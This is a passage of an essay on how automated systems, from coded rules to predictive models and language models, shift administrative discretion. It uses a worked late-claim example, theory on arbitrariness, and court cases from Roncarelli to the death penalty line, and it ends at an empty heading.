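# Human discretion and arbitrariness when AI systems make consequential decisions

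## What is discretion, and what changes when a machine decides?

Discretion is the authority to choose among permissible outcomes in a particular case, for reasons tied to the purpose of that authority. A judge uses it when setting bail, and a caseworker uses it when deciding whether to accept an excuse for a missed appointment. Doctors do much the same thing less formally when they depart from a treatment guideline, as do managers when they hire someone without the usual degree. Legislatures and employers grant discretion because they cannot foresee every case. They also have reason to worry about it, since two officials with the same discretion may treat similar people differently.

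Since the 1960s, public agencies and companies have handed a growing share of these decisions to software, or have put software between the official and the person concerned. The software's role ranges from printing the letter to making an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software makes, or determines in practice, without substantive human judgment. How this affects discretion depends a good deal on what kind of latitude the official had before.

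### The hole in the doughnut

In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the dough around it. Similarly, an official has discretion only within limits set by surrounding restrictions. So it is incomplete to say that an official "has discretion" without saying which standards bind her and who set them.

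Dworkin distinguished three senses of "discretion", two weak and one strong. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because the order sets the standard but he has to judge who the most experienced men are. A baseball umpire at second base has discretion in another weak sense, because nobody can overrule him on whether the runner beat the ball, even though the rule leaves him no choice about what matters. The sergeant has strong discretion if the lieutenant tells him to take any five men he likes, because that order contains no standard for the choice. Even then, others can criticise him for choosing stupidly or out of spite.

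Dworkin drew the distinction for a debate about judges. H. L. A. Hart, the leading legal theorist of the time, had argued that judges must make new law where existing rules run out, and Dworkin replied that legal principles still bind them there. The distinction is also useful well outside that debate, because much of what officials do with benefits or bail is discretion in the sense of the first order to the sergeant, where someone else has set the standard and applying it takes judgment.

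A rule fixes the result in advance ("over 60 mph is unlawful"), while a standard leaves the result to judgment ("drive at a reasonable speed"). Most schemes mix the two. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (McCann, 2023) gives the example of Vancouver's dog by-laws. An owner who supplies the required information and pays the fee gets a licence, and the clerk exercises no judgment. But the city also requires muzzles for dogs with a known propensity to attack without provocation, and somebody has to judge which dogs those are.

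Rules can't handle every case well, because a rule-maker has to pick a feature that is easy to check and hope that it tracks the rule's purpose. Suppose a legislature pays a housing allowance to people who have lost their jobs, provided they claim within 30 days. The deadline lets the agency check the facts while employers and landlords still have the records. Leila files on day 41, after spending most of the month in hospital. Two short telephone calls would confirm everything on her form, so excluding her does not serve the deadline's purpose. Another claimant waits until his old employer has gone bankrupt and its files have vanished, but he files on day 29 and is accepted. Lawyers call the deadline over-inclusive because it bars people like Leila, and under-inclusive because it fails to bar people like him. Moving it to 20 or 60 days would change which claimants are affected, but any deadline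 will treat some cases wrongly.

So the legislature adds a standard that lets the agency accept a late claim for "good cause". An official can now help Leila, but she cannot know beforehand whether they will, and the next official may take a different view of whether a hospital stay counts as good cause.

### The official with the file

The people who apply such clauses are mostly junior. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, called them street-level bureaucrats, a term still used for teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. His main claim was that they make policy as well as carry it out. Their combined decisions, and the routines they invent to cope with the workload, are what citizens get from the government, whatever the legislature intended.

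Lipsky recognised that street-level bureaucrats respond in theory to the individual in front of them, but in practice huge caseloads force them to process people in bulk. At best they find fair ways to do this, and at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Still, he thought in 1980 that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

Dutch agencies had already begun to give up discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces two of them over several decades. The older one, which awarded student grants, started out as a pure case of the street-level bureaucracy Lipsky described. Its officials knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. When parents were shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, officials estimated their incomes. They also gave girls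 less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

In an office like that, Leila's claim is a paper file containing a letter from the hospital. The caseworker reads the letter, perhaps rings the ward, and accepts or rejects the claim. He and the superior who signs the decision could each decide either way, though a court might later correct them both. Her chances therefore depend partly on who gets the file.

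### From the screen to the system

The student-grants department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s to store information and print decisions. Bovens and Zouridis describe a creeping process in which automating one step required the organisation to standardise the step before it. A template for the decision letter, for example, needs fixed categories, and those categories determine which facts the department collects. By the early 1980s officers could only accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they just pressed a button. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage the screen-level bureaucracy.

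In the screen-level version at Leila's agency, the caseworker enters two dates and the software proposes a refusal. A menu lists the recognised reasons for lateness, such as bereavement or a postal strike, but not a stay in hospital. The caseworker can reject the proposal if the software has a button for that. He can also cheat a little by picking the nearest wrong reason or typing an earlier date. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) say in *Automated Discretion* that manipulating the input like this was roughly what remained of discretion at the screen. But whoever drew up the menu could also have decided otherwise, and that person's choice settled the matter for every hospital patient at once.

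A new Student Finance Act in 1986 made the change official. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and only students who lodged an objection reached a person. From the later 1990s applicants increasingly entered the data themselves, so the clerks began to disappear as well. In this system-level bureaucracy, staff design and maintain the software, manage production, or answer questions and objections, but none of them handles ordinary cases.

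The second agency in the study collects traffic fines, and the legal change is easier to see there. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the matter, and a judge made the final decision. Then the legislature moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. A camera now photographs the number plate and a computer sends the fine. Someone who drives 15 kilometres an hour over the limit pays a fixed amount whatever the circumstances. The new law ended prosecutors' power to lower the fine for a driver who could show that a traffic sign was missing.

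The change also brings benefits. Bovens and Zouridis remark that an expert system will not look out of the window to check whether a student came by car. They also cite Dutch research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where software supported the whole decision. Most of the errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants still relied on it too heavily.

Not every office changes in this way. Bovens and Zouridis confined their argument to large "decision-making factories" with thousands of similar cases, and they thought the change most likely where the law already has an if/then form. Their study of two Dutch agencies is weak evidence about nursing or teaching, and they did not claim otherwise.

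Under the system-level arrangement, Leila types her dates into a website, and a program quickly subtracts one from the other, gets 41, and issues a refusal. No official decided anything, but that doesn't mean nobody could have decided otherwise.

### Where the choices go

Several people could have done so earlier, starting with the legislators. Software handles "within 30 days" easily and "good cause" badly, so an agency that wants to automate has a motive to ask for a law without "good cause". In both Dutch cases, detailed legislation arrived together with the computers. If the legislature dropped the good-cause clause to suit the program, the legislature decided against Leila.

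If the clause is still in the statute, the designers had to decide what to do with it. They could have added a field for hospital stays, sent every late claim to a person, or left the clause out. Designers regularly make such choices when they turn legal language into code, and they can get the law wrong. Bovens and Zouridis mention that the programmed version of the Dutch student travel allowance rested on an interpretation that the administrative court rejected. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives a starker example from a system for deciding who qualifies for a state-provided caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee.

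When an agency buys its software, the official who signs the contract also sets a good deal of policy, perhaps without noticing. Leila's old caseworker had to read her letter, but McCann points out that neither the people who buy the software nor those who design it see its effects at the front line.

The last group sets thresholds and risk criteria, which determine whose cases a human looks at. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Fraud-risk rules picked out the remaining returns for tax officials. Those officials still had discretion, but only over cases selected by criteria that someone else had set.

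Suppose Leila objects, and an official reads the hospital letter and grants the allowance from the first day. The original decision may still affect her elsewhere, because agencies pass data to one another's systems. In the Netherlands, the tax authority's figure for a person's income goes into a national database that other bodies use to calculate their own benefits. Zouridis and colleagues found that such systems have trouble with retroactive corrections. In some, staff could not delete a code after the agency had withdrawn the decision behind it, and could only attach a note that the code was wrong.

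Discretion has probably moved away from the front line less completely than the sequence of street, screen and system suggests. Zouridis and colleagues themselves cite later Dutch studies in which inspectors still behaved strategically around their systems, and in which front-line room for interpretation survived but had become harder to see. *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2023) found, in data on 549 Dutch inspectors, that automation lowered the discretion inspectors felt they had. Automation also went with a more legalistic style of enforcement and, oddly, with a more accommodating one, and the loss of felt discretion explained neither effect. Felt discretion may differ from actual discretion, but the result counts against the view that software affects officials only by restricting what they can do.

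### Three kinds of system

So far the machine has been a set of coded rules: people write the criteria and a program applies them. Coded rules give the same output for the same input, and with enough patience somebody can in principle find the line that sank Leila. (In practice it can be hard. Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules in their two old, much-patched systems virtually untraceable.)

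A predictive model estimates an unknown fact or future event for one person from patterns in data about many others. Developers choose an outcome to predict and a set of past cases, and an algorithm finds which features are associated with the outcome, so nobody writes the criteria by hand. The outcome may be an event, such as whether a borrower repaid, or an earlier human judgment, as when a program learns to grade essays the way past graders did.

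Suppose Leila's agency trains a model on old late claims and uses it to estimate the probability *p* that a new one is invalid. For Leila, *p* is 0.6, because many past claims that resembled hers on paper turned out to be invalid. Someone still has to choose the threshold above which the agency refuses a claim, and that choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *a* be how bad it is to pay an invalid claim and *b* how bad it is to refuse a valid one. Refusing does less expected harm than paying when *p* × *a* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*, or when *p* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the agency refuses Leila's claim. If refusing a valid claim is three times as bad as paying an invalid one, the threshold is 0.75 and the agency pays her. The manager who picked the threshold could have decided otherwise, as could the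 people who chose what to predict and from which records, and none of them has heard of Leila or her hospital stay.

Models of this sort also depend on the world and the law staying stable. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) mentions a public body that piloted an AI tool for housing benefit applications and abandoned it because the legislation changed too often for the tool to estimate incomes in advance.

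Large language models are the newest of the three kinds. They learn from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. An agency can give one the statute, its internal guidance and Leila's letter in ordinary prose and get back a recommendation with reasons. The missing menu entry no longer matters, since the model can process the word "hospital" wherever it occurs. But the choices have moved again, some to the company that trained the model and others to the employee who wrote its instructions, for instance by telling it to treat good cause narrowly. A differently worded letter about the same illness might also produce a different recommendation.

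Any of the three can either advise or decide. McCann distinguishes an algorithm that a decision-maker uses as a tool from one that makes the decision itself. Mitrou and colleagues add an arrangement in between, the human in the loop, in which a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect. If the model only advises, Leila's caseworker still has the authority to accept her claim against the recommendation, though he may not have the time, information or courage to do so.

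Some legislatures determine whether a machine may decide or only advise by how much discretion the law leaves. German administrative procedure law, as Mitrou and colleagues describe it, permits a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and there is no discretion in interpreting the conditions or choosing the result. Under that test, the words "good cause" would be enough to require a human decision in Leila's case. A legislature that wanted to automate the decision fully would first have to repeal those words, and then no caseworker would have the authority to excuse her eleven days.

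## What separates discretion from arbitrariness?

A caseworker with the authority to excuse Leila's eleven days can also misuse it. If he refuses her claim, she may well call the decision arbitrary. She might mean that she couldn't have predicted it, that he followed no rule, or that he had no good reason. These are different complaints, and not all of them mean that he did something wrong.

### What people mean by "arbitrary"

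In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) ask of each complaint whether the person making it has been wronged. Their examples are private lenders and employers, who are mostly free to choose customers and staff by their own criteria.

Creel and Hellman doubt that job applicants have a general right to predictability, even though unpredictable employers make it harder for people to plan their lives. An employer who advertises for certain qualifications may owe something to the people who applied because of the advertisement. If she does, her fault in disregarding those qualifications is breaking a promise or letting down people who relied on her, and calling her arbitrary adds nothing to that criticism. Creel and Hellman aren't sure she is always at fault even then. If she interviews three candidates who fit the advertisement, realises that she misunderstood the job, and hires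 someone quite different, they don't think she has wronged the three.

A manager who hires by mood follows no rule, but software rarely has this fault because it applies a set procedure to everyone. A rule too complicated for anyone to understand may be no better than none, but Creel and Hellman answer that we want explanations for reasons other than avoiding arbitrariness. An explanation can expose a racial criterion, tell a borrower what to change before she applies again, or let her correct an error, such as a bankruptcy that never happened.

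That leaves the complaint that the decision was unreasonable, which depends on whose interests the lender is supposed to serve. If she has a duty to serve the public or look after the borrower, she does wrong by neglecting it, whether or not she is arbitrary. If she has no such duty, the borrower can only complain that she is bad at pursuing her own interests, for instance because she uses a screening tool that the available evidence suggests is poor at identifying people who will repay. A single mistake wouldn't show that she is, since every tool makes mistakes and she may not have a better one. The complaint also sounds odd, because it implies that the lender owes it to the borrower to make money efficiently. On this view, a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but he hasn't wronged anyone.

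Creel and Hellman allow for exceptions. They hold that a refusal because of race wrongs the applicant, but for a reason other than arbitrariness. Race sometimes correlates with a trait the employer wants, and the refusal can then be rational from the employer's point of view. They also set criminal justice aside, because people there have other rights that make arbitrariness matter. Finally, they are discussing isolated decisions, and they do object when many lenders rely on the same tool or data, so that the same people get refused everywhere.

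Their argument is convincing about shoelaces, but it depends on the lender being free to pursue her own aims. Leila's caseworker doesn't have that freedom. The allowance isn't his money, and he has authority over it only for the purposes the legislature set it up for. If he turns her down for a reason unrelated to those purposes, he fails in a duty that the lender never had.

### The kind official

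The political philosopher Philip Pettit uses "arbitrary" in yet another sense. In *Republicanism* (1997) he applies it to power as well as to particular decisions. He starts from the old example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave may live comfortably, but only while the master's good mood lasts, so he has to watch that mood and keep the master happy. Pettit calls this domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, with nothing forcing him to consider the other's interests and opinions.

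In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit restated the idea in terms of control. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell him to return it only at a day's notice. If you ask for it tonight and he refuses, he interferes with you, but he doesn't dominate you, because he is following your instructions and you can end the arrangement.

Suppose Leila's caseworker is wise and generous. He accepts every late claim that deserves it, but he never gives reasons and nobody can overrule him. The complaints that Creel and Hellman examine would have little force against his decisions. On Pettit's account, his power is still arbitrary, and Leila has good reason to avoid offending him.

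Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the more traditional view that freedom is the absence of interference, reply that this exaggerates Leila's loss. If the caseworker is very unlikely to refuse a good claim, she is free to do almost everything she could do otherwise. She loses only certain combinations of options, such as being rude to him and still getting paid. It is also unclear how much control is enough. Leila doesn't control the appeal tribunal either, and her one vote gives her hardly any influence over the legislature. Pettit answers that citizens control the state together, on equal terms, and that each of them must also be able to contest particular decisions. Even someone who doubts that this counts as control can accept that the caseworker's good record does nothing to protect the next claimant if he changes.

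A decision can be arbitrary because the official had no relevant reasons for it, or because nobody could hold him to account for whatever reasons he had, and judges have worried about both.

### The restaurant owner's licence

English courts were setting limits on officials' discretion by 1598. In Rooke's Case, commissioners of sewers had charged one landowner for repairing a river bank that also protected several others. The court said their discretion ought to be "limited and bound with the rule of reason and law". The Federal Court of Australia's *Legal unreasonableness*, a judge's speech, quotes this phrase alongside a better-known one from the House of Lords' *Sharp v Wakefield* (1891), in which Lord Halsbury said that officials must exercise discretion "according to law, and not humour". In that case, magistrates had refused to renew a pub's licence. The Lords dismissed the appeal,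 holding that the magistrates could consider whether the neighbourhood needed a pub and did not have to find that anyone had misbehaved. The magistrates had a wide choice, but their reasons had to be relevant to licensing pubs.

The leading Canadian case is also about a liquor licence. Frank Roncarelli ran a high-class restaurant in Montreal that had been licensed for about 34 years. He was a Jehovah's Witness, and by November 1946 he had stood bail in about 380 cases for fellow Witnesses, none of whom defaulted. Police had arrested them, some repeatedly, for selling religious magazines without a pedlar's licence. Maurice Duplessis, the premier and attorney general of Quebec, told the head of the Liquor Commission to cancel Roncarelli's liquor licence and announced that he would never get another. The statute appeared to allow this, since the Commission could cancel any permit "at its discretion".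 Roncarelli kept the restaurant open without a licence for about six months before giving it up, and he sued Duplessis.

Roncarelli won in the Supreme Court of Canada. In *Roncarelli v Duplessis* (1959), Justice Ivan Rand wrote that when the state licenses a trade, "there is no such thing as absolute and untrammelled 'discretion'". Discretion required the Commission to weigh considerations relevant to the purpose of the liquor law. Standing bail had nothing to do with that purpose, and Rand compared cancelling Roncarelli's licence for it to refusing a man a permit because of the colour of his hair.

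Yet Duplessis had considered the decision carefully. He had the Commission's manager check that this was the right Roncarelli, consulted law officers, discussed the case in cabinet, and later testified that his conscience had left him no choice. He had a reason that he considered important, but the liquor law gave nobody authority to act on it. A decision can therefore be arbitrary in law even when the person making it is sincere and has thought it through.

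Justice Martland also found that the Commission had let Duplessis use a power the legislature had given only to the Commission. That would have made the cancellation invalid whatever the grounds.

Rand also explained why private life is different. In an older English case, a labour leader got some non-union workmen lawfully dismissed, and the House of Lords held that a malicious motive does not turn a lawful act into a wrong. Rand accepted the principle but thought it irrelevant, because Roncarelli held a public privilege and the statute implied a duty towards him. This distinction is close to the one that separates Creel and Hellman's lender from Leila's caseworker.

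Duplessis made the case easy to prove by boasting to the newspapers, but most officials with bad reasons keep quiet about them. Rand conceded that it might then be impossible to show what they had done. Canadian courts have since dealt with this partly by scrutinising the reasons officials give. In *Canada c. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed a registrar's decision to cancel the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to two undercover Russian spies. The registrar had relied on an exception for the children of diplomats and other employees of foreign governments. The court found it unreasonable to apply the exception to people whose parents had no diplomatic privileges or immunities.

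The judgment also sets a general test, quoted by McCann, that a reasonable decision rests on "an internally coherent and rational chain of analysis" and is justified in relation to the facts and the law. Judges normally apply this test with restraint, so they don't overturn a decision just because they would have decided differently. But according to *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov*, a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, reasons without any real analysis count as no reasons at all. A letter that gave Leila only the conclusion that she "has not shown good cause" would probably fail this test.

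The remaining legal fault is fettering, which means applying a fixed policy mechanically when the law requires the official to consider the individual case. McCann describes it as a breach of the duty to exercise discretion at all. Agencies may adopt guidelines to help a large staff reach similar results, but they may not treat those guidelines as binding limits on the discretion the legislature gave them.

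A British case shows how little an authority can need to do to avoid being arbitrary. The Board of Trade had discretion to award grants for new equipment and refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The Board listened to the company but did not change its mind, and in *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971) the House of Lords allowed the refusal to stand. Lord Reid said that an authority may have a policy so precise that it could be called a rule, provided the authority is always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

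### Three officers and a coin

Suppose Leila left hospital on day 28 and filed on day 41, and the statute still contains the good-cause clause. Any of several decision-makers could be assigned her file.

Anna reads the hospital letter, makes the two telephone calls, and accepts the claim. She has exercised discretion, because she could still check the facts and so accepting the claim did not undermine the deadline's purpose.

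Bram reads the same letter, but Leila was short with him on the telephone and he refuses out of irritation. His decision is arbitrary for the same reason as Duplessis's, since Leila's manners have nothing to do with housing or deadlines. He can hide this, but if he has to explain why several weeks in hospital are not good cause, he will need to invent an argument, and a superior may notice that it is weak.

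Carl refuses every late claim without opening it, because he has ninety other files to get through. He is predictable and impartial, and he has a reason, so it would be strange to accuse him of caprice. But he has fettered his discretion, and the good-cause clause has no effect in his office. He would have committed the same fault by accepting every late claim unread.

The result alone is therefore little evidence of whether a decision was arbitrary. Bram and Carl both refuse Leila, and so might a careful colleague, Dora. Dora accepts that nobody should have to fill in forms in a hospital bed. But Leila was at home from day 28, and Dora thinks thirteen days is too long to leave a short form. She says this in her letter and explains how to appeal. Her decision is harsh, but it is a use of discretion because she considered the case and gave a reason connected with the deadline.

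If Emil ignored the letter and tossed a coin, he would give every claimant the same chance, without prejudice. McCann nevertheless says that the duty not to be arbitrary rules out randomness as a part of discretion. Tossing a coin does look worse than what Bram did in one respect, because Bram at least read the file, while a coin toss gives the same odds to someone who spent the month in hospital and someone who spent it on the beach.

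Creel and Hellman point out that people often regard lotteries as a model of fairness, and that choosing to hold one can be reasonable. McCann mentions that British Columbia allots moose hunting by lottery. There are not enough moose for everyone who wants one, and the law specifies beforehand that chance will decide. In Leila's case, by contrast, the agency can pay every valid claim, and the legislature asked for a judgment about good cause.

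The coin is hardest to dismiss if Emil first reads everything and finds the arguments evenly balanced. Jon Elster, in *Solomonic Judgements* (1989), seriously considered settling some custody disputes by lot, since a long fight over which parent is slightly better may harm the child more than a wrong answer would. Courts tend to disapprove of this. The Supreme Court of Virginia removed a judge in 2007 partly because he had tossed a coin to decide where a child would spend part of Christmas. For late claims, the law can settle ties more simply by assigning the burden of proof. If claimants have to prove good cause, an evenly balanced claim fails, and if the agency has to disprove it, the claim succeeds.

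### When careful officers disagree

Anna and Dora considered the same facts and reached opposite results, but neither was arbitrary under the legal tests. The Australian Government Solicitor, summarising Australian case law, reports the view that a decision is not unreasonable if reasonable minds can differ on it. McCann makes a similar point about Canada, where claimants have a right to a decision made in the proper way but often not to a particular outcome. However, McCann notes that Canadian law recognises cases in which only one outcome is reasonable. If Leila had been unconscious until day 40, for example, it is hard to see what reason anyone could give for refusing her on day 41.

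This is unlikely to console a second claimant, Omar, whose facts are identical to Leila's. Her file goes to Anna, who grants the allowance, and his goes to Dora, who refuses it. Both officers act for relevant reasons, but the results differ only because different officers decided the cases, which is not a relevant reason to treat Leila and Omar differently. A system can therefore treat people arbitrarily even when none of its officials acts arbitrarily.

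We can apply the maxim "treat like cases alike" only once we have specified a purpose. Creel and Hellman, following the legal scholar Peter Westen, observe that people are alike or unlike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets are alike for a firm hiring widget makers, but not for a coach picking a men's basketball team. Leila and Omar are alike with respect to the deadline. Whether either of them is like a claimant who missed the date because her child was ill depends on the purpose of allowing for good cause, which Anna and Dora disagree about.

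At the least, the maxim requires each officer to be consistent in her own decisions. If Dora refuses Omar because of thirteen days at home, she can't accept the next patient who took fourteen unless she can point to a difference. The maxim also seems to require the agency to settle questions of meaning for everybody. Administrative Law Matters quotes a Canadian judge's view that the meaning of a law should not depend on who is applying it. One such question is whether a hospital stay can ever be good cause. Whether thirteen days was too long for this patient, given how ill she still was, is more a matter of weighing the facts, and some variation is probably unavoidable if officers are allowed to weigh them at all.

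The agency's managers could order Dora to agree with Anna, but then Dora would no longer be deciding, and under the law, the person who heard the case should generally decide it. McCann describes the compromise Canadian courts have worked out for tribunals. Members may meet to discuss a difficult issue, but a superior may not force them to attend, and nobody may take attendance or minutes. The discussion must stay on law and policy, and the members who heard the case make the decision. Officials who depart from past practice should also explain why, according to *Don't Just Do It, Justify It*, a Mondaq note for practitioners.

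The fullest proposal for reducing such differences is in *Discretionary Justice* (1969), by the American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis. He held that an official has discretion whenever the effective limits on his power leave him free to choose, a definition broad enough to include Bram's power to indulge his temper. Davis thought that legislatures gave officials far too much discretion, and that agencies should deal with the problem themselves rather than wait for better statutes. They should confine discretion by setting outer boundaries, structure it by regulating how officials choose within them, and check it by having someone else review the result.

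At Leila's agency, a rule rejecting every claim more than a year late, whatever the excuse, would confine the officers' discretion. Publishing their policies, reasons and past decisions would structure it, and a right of appeal would check it. Davis stressed openness because officials find it harder to be capricious when claimants can compare their decisions. He also liked rules written as worked examples. The agency might announce that someone who leaves hospital on day 28 and files by day 35 has good cause, and leave less similar cases for later.

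Davis didn't want to abolish discretion. McCann quotes his warning that "creativity is impossible without discretion" and his view that agencies should restore it where it has shrunk too far. But structure tends to become rigid. Once the agency has published day 35, a busy officer will start to treat day 36 as too late, and after a while she is doing what Carl does, though she documents it better.

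### Furman to Callins

American courts have faced this problem in death penalty cases. Before 1972, juries in most states with the death penalty chose between prison and death with almost no guidance. In *Furman v Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down three death sentences by five votes to four, with nine separate opinions. Justices Brennan and Marshall thought the penalty unconstitutional in all cases. The other three in the majority objected to how states were using it. Justice Stewart compared a death sentence to being struck by lightning, because only a random handful of the many people convicted of equally terrible crimes received one. Justice White saw no meaningful basis for distinguishing those few from the rest. Both justices made the same complaint as Omar, and neither had to show that any particular jury had behaved badly.

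States rewrote their laws, and in 1976 the US Supreme Court ruled on several of the new laws on the same day. In *Gregg v Georgia*, it upheld Georgia's law, which did roughly what Davis would have advised. Before a jury could choose death, it had to find at least one of ten listed aggravating circumstances at a separate sentencing hearing. The state's highest court then compared the sentence with those in similar cases.

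North Carolina had sought consistency by making death mandatory for all first-degree murder, and in *Woodson v North Carolina* the court struck this down. The main opinion reasoned that juries that found death too harsh would refuse to convict, so they would still be making an unguided choice, only less visibly. It also objected that a mandatory sentence treated defendants as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass", without considering who they were or exactly what they had done. James Woodson had waited in a car as a lookout while two other men robbed a shop and one of them killed the cashier. The mandatory law did not limit prosecutors' discretion to accept pleas, and they let the man who went inside with the killer plead guilty to a lesser offence, so he avoided the death penalty.

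Ohio tried something in between, letting a judge spare a murderer only on three listed grounds. Sandra Lockett, who was 21, had stayed in the getaway car during a pawnshop robbery in which an accomplice shot the owner. Her age and her minor part in the crime were not on the list, and she received a death sentence. In *Lockett v Ohio* (1978) the court's main opinion held that the sentencer must be free to consider anything about the defendant's character, record or offence that she offers as a reason for mercy. Justice White objected that the court had abandoned *Furman*. Justice Rehnquist thought that allowing anything to count as a reason for mercy would remove all limits on the discretion that the court had promised to guide.

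Justice Harry Blackmun, who had voted to uphold the death penalty in *Furman*, eventually decided that the problem had no solution. In 1994 the court declined to hear the appeal of Bruce Callins, a Texas prisoner, and Blackmun dissented. He argued that a state can achieve the consistency *Furman* required only by limiting what sentencers may consider, and can provide the fairness to the individual that *Lockett* required only by removing those limits. "A step toward consistency is a step away from fairness," he wrote. He also thought that race still affected who was sentenced to death. He believed that the Constitution guarantees both consistency and fairness to anyone who faces execution, and since no state could provide both, he concluded that no state could constitutionally execute anyone.

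Justice Antonin Scalia answered him in the same case. He agreed that the two requirements were incompatible, but pointed out that the text of the Constitution plainly contemplates capital punishment. If two rules made by judges cannot both be met, he reasoned, at least one of them must be a mistake. Four years earlier, in *Walton v Arizona* (1990), he had said that he would no longer enforce the *Woodson* and *Lockett* line of cases. Whether or not his argument about the Constitution succeeds, it gives up individual attention instead of reconciling it with consistency.

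Justice John Paul Stevens had offered a way to keep both in his dissent in *Walton*. He pictured all homicides as a pyramid. The law should use firm rules to exclude the great majority, at the base, from the death penalty. Death is a permissible sentence for all the crimes left at the tip, so a jury can show mercy there for any reason it finds in the case. On this view, the danger of giving juries unguided discretion over all killers becomes tolerable once the law limits that discretion to the worst of them.

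This is the best reply, but it depends on the rules at the base of the pyramid actually excluding people. Carol and Jordan Steiker argued in *Sober Second Thoughts* (1995) that they mostly didn't. They cited an estimate by David Baldus and colleagues that about 86% of the people convicted of murder in Georgia in the five years after its reform were still eligible for the death penalty. Rules that exclude so few people leave juries nearly as much discretion as they had before *Furman*.

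The criminologist Ernest van den Haag questioned whether the inconsistency matters, arguing that a murderer who deserves death gets what he deserves even if others equally guilty escape. Stephen Nathanson replied that a person can deserve a penalty and still have a complaint about how the state chose him for it. Nathanson seems right, at least when the person was chosen because of his race or a prosecutor's dislike of him, since van den Haag's argument would excuse those choices too.

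Blackmun also overstated the conflict between consistency and individual attention. If every jury agreed that waiting in the car counts for a great deal and a miserable childhood for a little, juries could examine each defendant's whole life and still treat like cases alike. In reality they disagree about the weights, and *Lockett* stops a state from reducing that disagreement by restricting juries to a fixed list of reasons. Consistency and individual attention conflict when many different people have to apply an open list of reasons, and the conflict grows as the list gets longer and the people differ more.

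Blackmun refused to trade one against the other because a life was at stake, but a housing agency can reasonably do so. It could announce that a hospital stay excuses any claim filed within two weeks of discharge, and let its officers consider excuses that nobody has thought of yet. The rule would cover both Leila and Omar with a day to spare. People with unusual excuses would still do better with Anna than with Dora, and some of them would win on appeal.

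## What can judgment of a single case supply that a general rule or model cannot?

The agency's two-week rule would settle Leila's claim and Omar's without anyone reading their letters, but it would not help the next claimant with an excuse nobody has anticipated. In *Of equity*, a short chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explained why there will always be such a claimant.

Aristotle notes that people praise the equitable man, which seems odd if what he does differs from what is just. He answers that equity is a kind of justice, one that corrects the law where it is too general. Legislators have to write in general terms, but on some subjects no general statement is right every time, so they write what holds for most cases and know that it will fail in others. Aristotle doesn't blame them, because the difficulty comes from the variety of human action. When an exception arises,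 he thinks the right course is to do what the legislator would do if he were present, and would have put in the law if he had thought of the case. He compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of each stone.

This gives an official less freedom than it may seem to, because he has to follow what the legislature would have wanted rather than his own preferences. In Leila's case that is fairly easy to work out, since the deadline exists so that the agency can check claims, and two telephone calls would check hers. It is harder when the legislators wanted different things from the same clause. Aristotle's argument also leaves open who should make the correction. It could be the officer with the file, a legislature that amends the rule every year, or perhaps a machine that can adapt the rule to each case equally well.

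### Individual fairness and individual justice

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends individual justice, the ideal that an official assesses each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal.

It is easy to confuse individual justice with other things that go by similar names. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020), Binns distinguishes it from two measures that computer scientists use. Group fairness compares totals. An agency might check, for example, that it accepts the same share of late claims from men as from women, or makes mistakes about them equally often. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares pairs of people and requires similar treatment for similar people. Someone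 first has to define a distance d(x, y) between any two claimants x and y, which is 0 if they are alike in every way that matters to the decision. If P(x) is the chance that the system accepts x, the condition is

|P(x) − P(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If Leila and Omar are at distance 0, they must have the same chance. If Leila and a third claimant are at distance 0.1, their chances may differ by at most ten percentage points.

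Emil, who tosses a coin for every claim, meets this condition because every claimant has the same 0.5 chance. Carl also meets it, because he refuses everyone. Individual fairness is a form of consistency, and an office can achieve it without considering the details of anyone's case.

Software with a better measure of distance would do more than Emil, but it would still give the same answer to everyone with the same entries on the form. Binns concludes that individual fairness is a kind of group fairness with very small groups. Individual justice, by contrast, requires that somebody be able to consider information the program leaves out and reason about it in ways the designers didn't plan. He also warns that if a human in the loop supplies this, human attention may be spread unevenly. If a person reviews only the cases of claimants who object, individual justice goes only to those who are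 good at objecting.

### Does anybody judge without generalising?

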